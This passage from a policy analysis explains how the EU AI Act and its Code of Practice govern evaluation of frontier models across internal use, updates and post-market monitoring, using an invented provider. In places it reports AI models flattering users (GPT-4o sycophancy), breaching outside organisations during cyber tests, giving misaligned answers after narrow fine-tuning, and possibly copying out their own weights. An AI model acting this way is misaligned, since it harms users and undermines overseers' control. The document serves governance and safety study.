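Samwald and colleagues do not explain how much evidence that judgement needs. The judgement must draw on model evaluations, but the only fixed deadline for a full assessment of a new model is when the signatory places it on the market. Before using a model internally, a signatory can apparently rely on lighter-touch evaluations, as long as they support its conclusion and it widens its safety margin to account for what it has not tested.

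The provider's obligations on 22 July therefore depend on the status of the internal use and on whether it follows the Code.

| Situation on 22 July | What the provider needs before its engineers start |
|---|---|
| Internal use places the model on the market; the provider follows the Code | A full assessment, normally with external evaluators, and a Model Report or interim report for the AI Office |
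| Internal use does not place the model on the market; the provider follows the Code | A judgement that the risks are acceptable, and any lighter-touch evaluation that its Framework ties to staff access |
| Internal use does not place the model on the market; the provider has not signed the Code | On the Commission's reading, continuous risk assessment, with more thorough work if staff access is a "key decision"; on the strict reading, nothing until release |

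The judgement is meaningful only if the provider tests the model with the permissions its engineers will give it. Misuse by anonymous criminals is a smaller concern than it will be in September. The provider needs to know whether the model might insert faults into code, copy its own weights out of the company, or help a disgruntled employee do either. The Code's definition of insider threats includes AI models as well as people. A cautious provider would start with a few engineers and read-only access, and test again before allowing the model to change production code.

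The AI Office may learn of this decision only afterwards. The provider must describe in its Model Report how it has used the model, including to develop or oversee other models, and how it decided to proceed. The invented provider's report is due on 1 September. The provider must also keep track of its key decisions and show them to the AI Office on request, but the AI Office has to know there is something to ask about before it can make that request.

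### A model that is never released

Suppose the invented provider later pre-trains a separate model with 3×10²⁶ FLOP and keeps it for its own AI research. If staff in Dublin use it through an internal system, the model is on the market under the Commission's interpretation, and the provider must complete a full assessment before they start using it. If only staff outside the EU use it, for work that is not essential to any product and affects nobody's rights in the EU, the company probably never places it on the market. In that case the company is not the model's provider under the Act, and Article 55 probably does not apply.

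A company that has signed the Code may still have to judge the risks acceptable before using the model. But it would face no deadline for a full assessment or a Model Report, because both depend on placing the model on the market. The Code's rules on reassessment would not apply either, because they require something to undermine the justification in a Model Report, and this model has no such report. Kwon and Casper note that the main document on an internal system is then the Framework, which describes the company's general approach rather than the results for one model.

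The code that an internal model writes may run in products that millions of people use, and the models it helps to train may inherit its faults. This weakens one defence of this outcome, that a model without customers seems to have no value chain through which harm could spread, as the definition of systemic risk requires. Kwon and Casper contrast the EU rules with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which explicitly mention internal use and require quarterly summaries about it. Those laws also have gaps, because regulators receive summaries instead of the underlying evaluation data.

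### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents took part. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including one internal model, breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

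In these cases the harm occurred during testing, so a full assessment before release would not necessarily have prevented it. More testing is not enough either, because the tests themselves gave the models the opportunity to cause harm. A provider needs to check that the test environment is isolated before it measures dangerous abilities, and check again whenever the model gains tools or network access. The Code already calls for sandboxes (isolated environments for running a model) to protect against models copying themselves out. Running an evaluation is also arguably a "use" of the model under Measure 4.2, so a signatory should judge the risks of a dangerous test before starting it. Anthropic's incidents are evidence of faulty set-up more than late evaluation, and neither company's case proves that an earlier test would have revealed the problem.

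OpenAI's handling of its next model is closer to what Measure 4.2 describes. On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet strengthened controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). It began releasing Astra on 3 September, almost four weeks after a risk assessment had led it to restrict its own staff's work on the model.

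## Evaluation before updates and new versions are released

After the hypothetical provider releases its model on 1 September 2026, its own updates don't create a new model, because they all build on the same pre-training run. If the provider has signed the Code, it may still have to repeat the full assessment before it ships an update. Measure 1.2 requires this under the same conditions that require a signatory to update its Model Report, which are set out in Measure 7.6.

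### When the reasons for release no longer hold

Every Model Report must justify the provider's conclusion that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. A signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined". Even a small change can therefore require an update if the justification depended on what changed.

Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds. The right-hand column applies them to the invented provider.

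| Ground for updating the report | How it could arise |
|---|---|
| A condition that the provider named in its own report has come about | The provider relied on keeping its weights secret, and somebody steals them |
| The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed or will change materially | The provider trains the model further, gives it new tools or lets it compute for longer |
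| The model's use, or its integration into AI systems, has changed or will change materially | A customer builds it into software that runs power stations |
| A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one | Criminals use a rival's comparable model to shut down a hospital network |
| New developments suggest that the earlier assessment is materially inaccurate | Researchers publish a technique that adds ten points to scores on cyberattack tasks |

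The words "will change" mean that a provider planning a large update cannot wait for customers to discover its effects. Some of the other grounds, such as the stolen weights and the new research technique, can arise without any action by the provider. These two do not change the model, but they weaken the reasons for thinking it safe.

A provider can make the test more precise by naming specific conditions in its report. In the earlier example, the finished model scored 52% on a set of cyberattack tasks, and the provider added a safety margin of 15 points. Suppose the next tier, which would require stronger safeguards, starts at 80%. The provider can state that its justification fails once the measured score reaches 65%, because 65 plus 15 is 80. An update that scores 66% then triggers a full assessment without debate about what "materially" means. But a provider may instead name a vague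 condition, such as a significant increase in capability, which would leave the meaning of "materially" open to debate.

### Deliberate changes

When something outside the provider's control undermines the justification, the provider should complete the updated report within a reasonable time after becoming aware of it. If the cause is instead a deliberate change that the provider makes available on the market, the provider must finish the full assessment and the updated report before releasing that change.

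A provider may make a new version available on the market before its official launch. Many companies first run an A/B test, in which they give the new version to a small share of users and compare the results with the old one. If those users include customers in the EU, the provider has probably already made the new version available on the market. If the hypothetical provider wants to try its December update on 1% of its European users from 16 November, it should finish the assessment before 16 November rather than by 1 December.

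The AI Office may receive evaluation results later for an update than for a first release. A provider must give the AI Office the original Model Report by the time it places the model on the market, but under Measure 7.7 it has five business days to send an updated report after confirming it. If the invented provider confirms the updated report on Monday 30 November and releases the new version the next day, the AI Office might not receive the report until 7 December. The allowance of up to 15 business days for a provider acting in good faith also covers updates.

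The AI Office should at least know that a large update is coming. Each Model Report must outline how the provider intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ in capabilities and propensities. The September report should therefore mention the reinforcement learning planned for December. If the provider has also signed the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), it must revise its general technical documentation for updated versions and keep the earlier editions until ten years after the model was placed on the market.

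### Who decides whether a change is material

The provider decides whether a change is material, and the Code does not define "material". The phrase "reasonable grounds" limits the provider's discretion, because the standard is what a sensible provider would believe given the evidence. But the provider also controls how much evidence exists. If it doesn't test an update, it may have no reason to think that anything important has changed. The cost of a full assessment also gives it a reason not to look closely for such changes.

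The Code does not specify what evidence a provider needs before treating a change as immaterial. It also does not require the provider to tell the AI Office about each such decision unless asked.

Lighter-touch evaluations fill part of this gap. A provider may tie them to stages of development, inference compute or affordances, which match the changes that Measure 7.6 mentions (further post-training, a larger inference budget and new tools). A provider that runs a quick evaluation at every such change will usually have some evidence about its effects. However, Samwald and colleagues offer these trigger points only as examples. If a Framework ties evaluations only to pre-training compute and fixed dates, an update could reach customers before the next evaluation.

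A provider could close the gap by treating every change to the weights, safeguards, tools or inference budget as material until a test indicates otherwise. This rule would fit naturally in the provider's Framework. For example, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written from the perspective of a hypothetical developer, has a section on Model Report updates that could include it. The rule would still depend on testing for the right things, as OpenAI found in April 2025.

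### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company had recognised the problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

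The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change rewarded the model during reinforcement learning for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company initially thought that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

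OpenAI's automated evaluations of the combined version generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. Commenting on OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' impressions.

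Neither Article 55 nor the Code applied at the time. If they had, people could have disagreed about whether the update posed a systemic risk, though public mental health is among the concerns signatories must consider when identifying such risks. The case is more useful for showing how Measure 7.6 would work. Before launch, almost the only evidence that the model had got worse was the impressions of a few testers. A provider that counted only measured results as "reasonable grounds" would have had no reason to start a full assessment.

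Checks for the most severe harms might not have run either. OpenAI said its checks for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons applied to "potentially frontier models", and a routine personality update could easily fall outside that category. After the episode, the company concluded that no launch is "small", added tests for sycophancy, and decided that behavioural problems could block a launch.

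### A changed prompt and narrow fine-tuning

A provider can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. In July 2025, xAI changed the instructions for Grok, the chatbot that replies to users on the social network X. Among other things, xAI told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering. Grok then published antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. In its apology, xAI said the faulty update had been active for 16 hours and was independent of the underlying language model.

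Under the Code, a signatory must include the system prompt in its Model Report, so changing the prompt makes the report at least slightly out of date. Most prompt edits don't undermine the case for releasing a model, so four weeks of evaluation for each would be excessive. An automated test lasting a few hours would be more proportionate. But to catch Grok's failure, the test would have needed to include hostile posts like those the chatbot was being told to imitate, because polite questions from a standard benchmark might not have revealed the problem.

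Fine-tuning can have equally unexpected effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. On a set of selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example recommending that AI enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the requests in the examples so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, although the code was the same.

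In a further account published in *Nature* in January 2026, the researchers reported misaligned answers in as many as half of cases for some models. They deliberately used harmful training data, so these rates do not indicate how often ordinary updates go wrong. Their control experiment is more instructive because it suggests that the amount and subject of the training data are poor predictors of how the model will behave. A provider that retested only the model's programming ability after a programming update would have missed the misalignment.

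The update uses very little compute. If each of the 6,000 examples contained 500 tokens, the total would be 3 million tokens. For a model originally trained on 10 trillion tokens, that is about one part in 3 million, far below the one-third criterion for an outsider's modification. Compute may be a reasonable way to decide who should become a provider, but not whether an update is safe to release without testing.

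Harmless data can weaken safeguards too. In an earlier experiment, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 chat model on a common set of ordinary instructions and answers (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023). The share of harmful requests it complied with rose from less than 1% to about 16%. Llama 2 is old, and newer safeguards may survive fine-tuning better, but a provider would have to test its own model to find out.

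### Similarly safe or safer versions

A provider can also show that a change does not matter by passing the tests for a similarly safe or safer model in Appendix 2 of the Code, though this is more demanding. In the Code's comparisons, "model" means a single version, so the hypothetical provider can compare its December version with its September one. The September version can normally serve as the safe reference model because it has been through a full assessment.

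As with a first release, the provider checks each risk for new ways to cause harm, higher benchmark scores and other differences that matter. It must also allow a wide enough margin for measurement errors and anything it doesn't know about the reference model.

Two published copies of these tests differ. The PDF by Samwald and colleagues includes architecture and affordances among the differences that a provider must consider. The copy in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* omits both, but requires the benchmarks to measure general capabilities as well as those specific to the risk. This could matter when a model gets a new tool, which changes its affordances but may not change its benchmark scores. Both copies also exclude a version if there are other reasonable grounds to think it riskier, so a provider that ignored the tool would take a risk under either. The safest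 course is to satisfy both wordings.

If a version passes, its provider can skip external evaluation before release. The provider also doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to the version for testing afterwards, or publish a summary of its Model Report. It must still justify the comparison to the AI Office. If the change triggers Measure 7.6, the provider must still do a full assessment, though that assessment involves less work.

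A provider must run benchmarks and explain its decision to skip only the external evaluation, but it can skip the whole assessment if it considers its update immaterial, without meeting any stated standard of evidence. Providers could sensibly remove this inconsistency by using the tests in Appendix 2 to judge materiality. The Code does not require this, but doing so would give a provider a good answer if the AI Office later asked why it had not reassessed.

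Small differences can also accumulate. If a provider releases ten versions in a row, each scoring one point higher than the last on a cyberattack benchmark, each increase may be within the margin of error, yet the final version scores ten points more than the original. A version can apparently become the reference for the next once its assessment is complete and the AI Office has its report, even if no external evaluator examined it. Pacchiardi and colleagues' proposal for identifying new models avoids this problem by measuring the distance from the original. A provider should likewise compare each version with the last one that external evaluators examined.

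### When a reference model loses its status

Suppose the provider relies on the September version to avoid external evaluation of the December version for manipulation. On 15 January 2027, the provider learns that a political campaign has used the September version to deceive voters on a large scale. The September version may no longer qualify as a safe reference, because there are now reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

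The provider then has six months, until 15 July 2027, to find another suitable reference model or complete everything it skipped for the December version. Read on its own, this rule would allow the provider to keep a version with a discredited safety case on the market for those six months without external evaluation.

Other parts of the Code can require the provider to act before the six months end. Samwald and colleagues count reference models among the "similar models" whose serious incidents can trigger a report update. The January incident is therefore also a reason to reassess the December version within a reasonable time. If the provider concludes that the risk is unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to act before proceeding, for instance by restricting or withdrawing the model. The six months are best understood as time to complete missing work on a version that still appears safe.

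### The December update

The invented provider's update uses 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning, and Measure 7.6 specifically mentions further post-training as a way capabilities can change materially. The provider probably hopes to sell a more capable model, although it could in principle have spent all that compute on something harmless, such as a more consistent writing style. If it advertises large improvements to customers, it would struggle to argue to the AI Office that nothing material had changed.

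The provider should therefore plan a full assessment. If evaluators need 20 business days, they must receive the finished weights on Monday 2 November to report by Friday 27 November. The provider can then decide on 30 November whether to release the model the next day. If the provider started an A/B test in the EU on 16 November, evaluation would have to start by 19 October.

These dates also limit the training schedule. The provider needs about 63 days for the reinforcement learning if it uses computation at the same rate as from March to August. To finish by 30 October, it has to begin around 28 August, four days before it releases the first version. The provider should therefore plan how to test the update before the September launch.

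The provider can keep its interviews with experts, its risk scenarios and many of its test designs. It has to repeat the cyberattack and coding tests, because reinforcement learning often improves those abilities. If the new score is 66%, the provider has met the condition it set in its report and must put the next tier's safeguards in place before release. If the manipulation benchmarks show no increase, and no other difference suggests a greater risk, the provider can do without external evaluators for manipulation while still using them for cyber offence.

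### Patches, tools, inference and smaller models

In October, the provider discovers that users can get dangerous instructions by disguising their requests as poetry. It fine-tunes the model to refuse such requests. Read literally, Measure 7.6 could require a full assessment before the provider releases this patch, because the patch deliberately changes the model's propensities. Customers would then use the version with the known flaw for four weeks.

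The better reading is that discovering the flaw, rather than patching it, undermined the justification. The provider can release the patch after a quick test and complete the new report within a reasonable time. This fits its continuous duty under Measure 1.2 to implement mitigations in response to what it finds. The quick test should also cover unrelated behaviour, because narrow fine-tuning can affect it. If the flaw came from a recent update, returning to the previous version, as OpenAI did, may be safer because the provider has already assessed that version and observed it in use.

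A new tool may let the model do things that it could previously only describe. A currency converter is unlikely to matter, but a command line with internet access could let the model carry out a cyberattack, so the provider has to repeat the relevant tests with that tool available. The provider may already have run these tests, since a full assessment must test the model with integrations that match those the provider is planning or considering. If the September evaluation included the same tool, its results may still be valid when customers get the tool in October.

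Giving a model more inference compute can also improve its performance without any further training. Suppose the September evaluators found that each fourfold increase in the computation allowed per task added six points to the cyberattack score, reaching 52% at the largest budget they tried. The provider now wants to offer customers 16 times that budget. If the trend continues, the expected score is

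52 + 6 · log₄(16) = 64%.

That is one point below the 65% at which the provider's justification fails, and the forecast is almost certainly off by more than one point. The provider should test the model at the new budget before offering it. If September's tests had already covered that budget, the provider could reuse those results.

The last case is a smaller, cheaper version that the provider distils from a larger model. The similarly safe route works best for this kind of release. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Siméon Campos illustrates the clause with a developer that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the developer has demonstrated that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar mitigations to Sonnet and Haiku, it can build on that work for the two smaller models.

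The mitigations need testing because a small model trained to imitate a larger one's answers may not refuse dangerous requests as reliably. Lower benchmark scores can also be misleading when a model is much cheaper to run. If the large model succeeds at an attack in 20% of attempts and the small one in 8%, at a tenth of the cost, an attacker can make ten attempts with the small model for the price of one with the large model. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%, so the small model increases the risk even though it passed the benchmark test. The provider should catch this when it considers other differences between the versions, since the Code lists scalability among the sources of systemic risk.

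### Whether reassessment can keep pace

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly a year, or about one every ten weeks. Full evaluations lasting 20 business days each would have taken up about 40% of that time. Companies also make many smaller changes, sometimes several in a week. A provider could reasonably object that it cannot reassess its model at that rate, and that trying would delay security fixes and occupy the few qualified external evaluators with trivial changes.

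Under the Code, providers need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate, and scrutiny should be in proportion to the risk. A full assessment after a narrow change may therefore consist mostly of earlier results, with new tests for the one or two risks that the change affects. The safety margin may also cover small gains in capability.

This answers much of the objection, but it assumes the provider can tell which results a change has affected. OpenAI's separate tests of each change did not predict how the changes would behave together, and Betley and colleagues' model behaved badly in areas far from its new training data. Reuse is safest for material that doesn't depend on the model's exact behaviour, such as risk scenarios and expert interviews, and riskier for scores, particularly those measuring whether the model refuses or deceives.

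Providers can reduce the burden of evaluation by combining small changes into fewer releases and testing the combined version. They can also test planned tools and larger inference budgets in advance, so that later changes stay within what they have already tested. Neither method would suit a company that changes its model every few days. Such a company would have to rely on automated tests for most releases and periodically compare the current version with the last fully assessed one.

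## Monitoring and periodic re-evaluation after release

Signatories of the Code have to monitor their models after release and reassess the most capable ones at fixed intervals, even if they ship no updates, because people may learn to do more with an unchanged model. Suppose the hypothetical provider cancels its December update and keeps the September model's weights, system prompt and tools the same. The test results from August 2026 could still be misleading by the following spring.

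### How an unchanged model becomes riskier

The most direct cause is better software around the model. For long tasks, customers often build a scaffold, a program that splits the task into steps, passes each step to the model, runs tools and checks the results. In the earlier example of a ten-step task, a model that got each step right with probability 0.8 completed about 11% of its attempts. Suppose the task is a cyberattack, and in November an outsider publishes a scaffold that detects when a step has failed and lets the model retry it once. The chance of success at each step rises to 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, and the chance of completing the attack rises to 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%, even though nobody has retrained the model.

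This calculation assumes that the scaffold detects every failure and that the second try is independent of the first, so a real scaffold would probably help less. But evaluators who tested the model in August with a weaker scaffold would still have underestimated what an attacker could do with it in November.

Users also find uses that evaluators did not think of, and they share ways around safeguards. Researchers may develop better ways to elicit a model's abilities and discover one that it had all along. This changes only the provider's estimate of the risk, but the provider may have judged the risk acceptable because of the old estimate. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* gives a similar reason for evaluating models repeatedly: new capabilities and risks can appear while companies develop and deploy a model.

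Even if the safety margin covers such gains, a provider can find out how much of it is left only by testing again. The invented provider's 15 points would cover a modest improvement in scaffolds, but it chose that margin in August, based on what it expected then.

### What providers have to monitor

Under Measure 3.5, signatories monitor a model after release to check whether its risks might have become unacceptable and whether its Model Report needs an update. They must also use their best efforts to gather information to forecast when they will have a model that reaches the next risk tier. If a provider runs its own chatbot or other product on the model, it must monitor the model there too.

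Samwald and colleagues list eleven examples of monitoring methods. Some rely on people to report problems, for example through user feedback, anonymous reporting channels or bug bounties, which are payments for finding faults. In others, the provider itself searches software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of misuse, or analyses logs in ways that protect users' privacy. It may also monitor a model's hidden chains of thought, the written reasoning that users of some hosted models cannot see. Signatories must take these examples into account but do not have to use them all.

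Monitoring mostly reveals what people have already tried. Logs might show that a thousand customers have connected the model to the same scaffold, but not how well the model would perform in an attack that nobody has attempted. The provider should therefore also run the lighter-touch evaluations in its Framework, for example by running its cyberattack tasks every month with the best scaffold publicly available at the time.

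The AI Office issued its first formal requests for information soon after its enforcement powers began. They included questions about how providers monitor models on the market, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August 2026, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August.

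### Access for independent evaluators

Signatories must also give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators "adequate free access" to the model after release. For each systemic risk, evaluators must have access to the most capable version on the market, its chains of thought if available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. "Free" most naturally means without charge, which matters because long tests of a large model can be expensive. The provider may give access through a programming interface, on its own premises or hardware, or by publishing the weights. The exemption for similarly safe models also applies to this requirement.

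The provider chooses the evaluators but must publish its selection criteria. It may use their results only to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and may not train its models on their inputs or outputs without permission. It also may not retaliate against evaluators for their findings, for instance by suing them or closing their accounts. This protection applies only if evaluators follow the provider's disclosure procedure and do not deliberately disrupt the service without permission, misuse users' data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats.

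That procedure must not let the provider delay publication by more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk. If evaluators report a flaw to the hypothetical provider on 1 March 2027, they can normally publish it by 12 April, which gives the provider six weeks to fix it first.

This is a weaker guarantee of testing than a full assessment, because the provider must give evaluators access but need not ensure that they test anything. Samwald and colleagues set no deadline and no minimum number of evaluators, and a researcher with access may lack the money or time to use it. The provider could still learn a great deal at little expense, since outsiders may test for dangers that its own staff have overlooked.

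### The six-month report

A signatory must give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for each of its most capable models on the market. The comparison is with the signatory's own models, so a small company's best model is covered even if larger companies sell much stronger ones. The Code does not specify how many of a company's models count as its most capable.

The updated report must be based on a full assessment, so in practice the deadline also applies to re-evaluating the model. The Code sets no other fixed interval for re-evaluation. The usual rules on reusing earlier results and involving external evaluators apply.

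The invented provider delivers its first report on 1 September 2026. Without a December update, the next one is due by 1 March 2027. Evaluators who need 20 business days would have to start by 1 February to finish on Friday 26 February, which leaves the provider one working day to make its decision and deliver the report. Starting a week or two earlier would be more sensible. The provider probably cannot use the 15 extra business days, which are meant "to facilitate the placing on the market of a model", because no release depends on this report.

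If the provider releases the December update after all and delivers the updated report on 7 December, the most natural reading is that the six months run from that delivery, so the next report is due by 7 June 2027. A provider that releases large updates every few months may therefore never have to prepare a separate six-month report.

For a provider that has not signed the Code, the European Commission says only "regular intervals", without specifying their length, so the provider could choose nine months if it can justify the longer gap.

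### The exception for unchanged models

A signatory does not have to provide the six-month report if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" have not changed since the last one. Read literally, "or" could exempt a model whose propensities are unchanged but whose capabilities have grown. That would defeat the purpose of the rule, so the exemption should apply only if all three are unchanged.

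The provider decides whether its model has changed, and the Code does not specify what evidence it needs. A signatory has to reassess a model before an update only if the change is material enough to undermine its earlier conclusions, but the exception from the six-month report is stricter because it does not contain the word "materially". A company that ships twenty small patches between September and March, each too minor to need a full assessment, has still changed the model and should not qualify for the exception. The six-month report then covers the patches' combined effect.

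If the provider has not modified a model, whether its capabilities have changed depends on what counts as a capability. On a narrow reading, a model with the same weights has the same capabilities, whatever software customers build around it. The list of grounds for updating a report supports this reading, because it mentions changes in how people use the model and developments that undermine earlier evaluations separately from changes in capabilities. On a broader reading, a model's capabilities include whatever people can now get it to do. Samwald and colleagues define elicitation as measuring the full range of capabilities that "can likely be attained", and they count access to tools among a model's affordances.

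The narrow reading fits the text better for capabilities but is harder to defend for affordances, because a customer who connects the model to new tools changes what it can do in the world. Under either reading, the exemption removes only the six-month deadline. The provider must still reassess the model if a new scaffold materially undermines the reasons for judging the risk acceptable.

Under the narrow reading, the provider can prove its case from records, such as a fingerprint of the weights and a log of every change to prompts, tools, safeguards and computing limits. Under the broader one, it has to test the model again with current tools. In August the invented provider's model solved 260 of 500 cyberattack tasks, or 52%. In February, with the best public scaffold, it solves 275, or 55%. It has gained 40 tasks that it failed before and lost 25 that it used to solve. With b for the tasks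 gained, c for the tasks lost and n for the total, the standard error of the change is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

which is about 1.6 percentage points here. The 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to a rise of about 6 points. By the usual statistical standard, the provider has not shown that the score rose. But it has not shown that the score stayed the same either, and the exemption requires the latter.

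Even at the upper end of the interval, the new score would be about 58%, below the 65% at which the provider said its justification would fail. The provider should still deliver the report on 1 March, but on this evidence it has no reason to withdraw the model or add the next tier's safeguards.

### The other two exceptions

A signatory can also skip the report if it will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month. This spares evaluators from testing a model that is about to be replaced. If the invented provider plans to release a stronger model on 22 March 2027, it need not report on the old one on 1 March. The Code does not cover what happens if the release slips to May. The safest reading is that the exemption ends as soon as the provider knows it will miss the date, so it should start the overdue assessment then.

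The six-month reports stop once a model is no longer among its provider's most capable, which may happen after the provider releases several stronger ones. Millions of people might still be using the older model, perhaps because it is cheaper. The provider must continue to monitor it and reassess it if the reasons for its release no longer hold, but is not required to reassess it on a fixed schedule.

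The third exception covers a model that is similarly safe to a reference model for every systemic risk the provider has identified, so a model that meets this standard for manipulation but not for cyber offence does not qualify.

### Incidents and near misses

Serious incidents and near misses can require a new assessment at any time. Samwald and colleagues define a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Events involving competitors' similar models also count, so signatories have to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases as well as their own logs. They must also tell users and downstream companies about any direct channels for reporting incidents.

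The provider has to decide whether the event undermines its reasons for judging the risk acceptable. If the safeguards stopped a criminal's attempt to misuse the model, the event might support those reasons. If the attempt failed only because the criminal mistyped an address, it would be evidence that the safeguards do not work, and the provider would probably need to do a full assessment.

Providers have much less time to report an incident than to complete the reassessment. If the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, the provider has two days from learning of its model's involvement to send the AI Office an initial report. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. The same limits apply when the provider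 suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model led to the harm.

On 10 February 2027, the invented provider learns that criminals used its model to break into a hospital's patient records. If this is a serious breach that did not disrupt the hospital's operations, the initial report is due by 15 February. The provider must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. There is no fixed deadline for resolving the incident. Under the Code, it counts as resolved only after the provider has taken measures to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks and to repair the harm where possible.

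By 10 February, the provider is already evaluating the model for its six-month report, due in March. It should add tests based on the method the criminals used. If those tests take until April, the provider should still deliver the report on time, explain what is missing, and update it when the tests are finished. If it already has good evidence that the risk is unacceptable, it cannot leave the model unchanged while the tests continue.

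Lawyers and commentators disagree about which events providers have to report. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) suggests that the Act may not have required one of OpenAI's reports. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the break-in at Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The European Commission's guidelines cover serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", which could mean attacks on the model, attacks by it, or both. The Code is clearer, because it covers breaches that resulted from the model's involvement.

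The dispute matters less for re-evaluation, because an event that falls short of a serious incident may still be a near miss, and either can require a signatory to do a new assessment. The signatory does not have to report every near miss separately, however, so the AI Office may learn of one only when the signatory updates its Model Report or describes a pattern of near misses behind a later incident.

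OpenAI and Anthropic informed the Commission of their 2026 incidents before making them public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, which relays a Reuters report. A Commission official said the incidents showed the importance of "putting in place the necessary monitoring activities". These incidents happened during tests, so monitoring customers alone would have missed them. Providers also need to monitor their own use of a model after its release.

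### The yearly Framework assessment

A signatory must assess its Framework at least every 12 months after placing a model on the market. For the invented provider, the assessment is due by 1 September 2027. A signatory must assess its Framework sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework is no longer adequate or that it has not followed the Framework, for example after an incident that suggests a model's risks are unacceptable.

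The provider checks whether its staff followed its procedures and whether those procedures suit its models and its plans for the next 12 months. This review does not in itself require new tests of the model, but it can change when the provider tests. If staff skipped two monthly evaluations because nobody was responsible for them, the provider has to record the lapse and plan how to prevent another. If scaffolds built by outsiders improved the model faster than expected, the provider might decide to test every two weeks.

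If the assessment shows that the Framework needs updating, the provider must update it without undue delay and give the AI Office the new version. The Code does not require the provider to send the office the assessment itself, so a review that leads to no changes may stay within the company unless officials ask for it.

### When the duty ends

Under the Code, post-market monitoring lasts until the "retirement of the model from being made available on the market". If the invented provider hosts its model and closes public access on 1 September 2028, monitoring ends that day. But the European Commission also counts "use" as part of a model's lifecycle, so the duty under Article 55 may last longer if the company's staff continue to use the model. The weights can also still be stolen, and signatories must protect them until they securely delete or publish them.

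For an open-weight model, which anyone can download, monitoring may have no clear end. The provider can remove the files from its own page, but other people may have copied them to other sites or to their own computers. The Code does not settle whether "made available" refers only to the provider's own supply or also to supply by others. If it includes supply by others, monitoring might never end. The narrower reading gives providers a definite end date, but a provider could then end its monitoring by deleting a download link, which would not reduce the risk from thousands of copies still in use. The Commission's mention of "use" is an argument against relying on the narrower reading.

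While the duty lasts, the provider of an open-weight model has fewer ways to act on what it learns than the provider of a hosted model.

| Task after release | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing how people use it | The provider can analyse logs, within the limits of privacy law and its contracts | The provider depends on public traces, reports from users and any service it hosts itself |
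| Fixing a flaw | The provider can change the version that all customers use | The provider can publish a corrected version, but users can keep the old one |
| Restricting use | The provider can close accounts, add filters or remove tools | The provider can set licence terms, which are hard to enforce against anonymous users |
| Withdrawing the model | The provider can switch it off | The provider can stop distributing it and ask other sites to remove it, but cannot retrieve private copies |
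| Allowing outside tests | The provider has to give evaluators access | Anyone can test the published weights, but evaluators may still need a separate version with fewer safeguards |

When a model is copied onto a customer's own servers, the provider may not see the logs, but it knows who has the weights and can use its contract with the customer to require incident reports, updates and eventual deletion.

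Some methods can help providers track open-weight models. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that watermarking and model identification can help researchers trace models' outputs and study how models spread, if people use these methods properly and consistently. That condition is a serious limitation for open-weight models, because someone who runs the weights on a private computer may be able to remove a watermark or leave it out.

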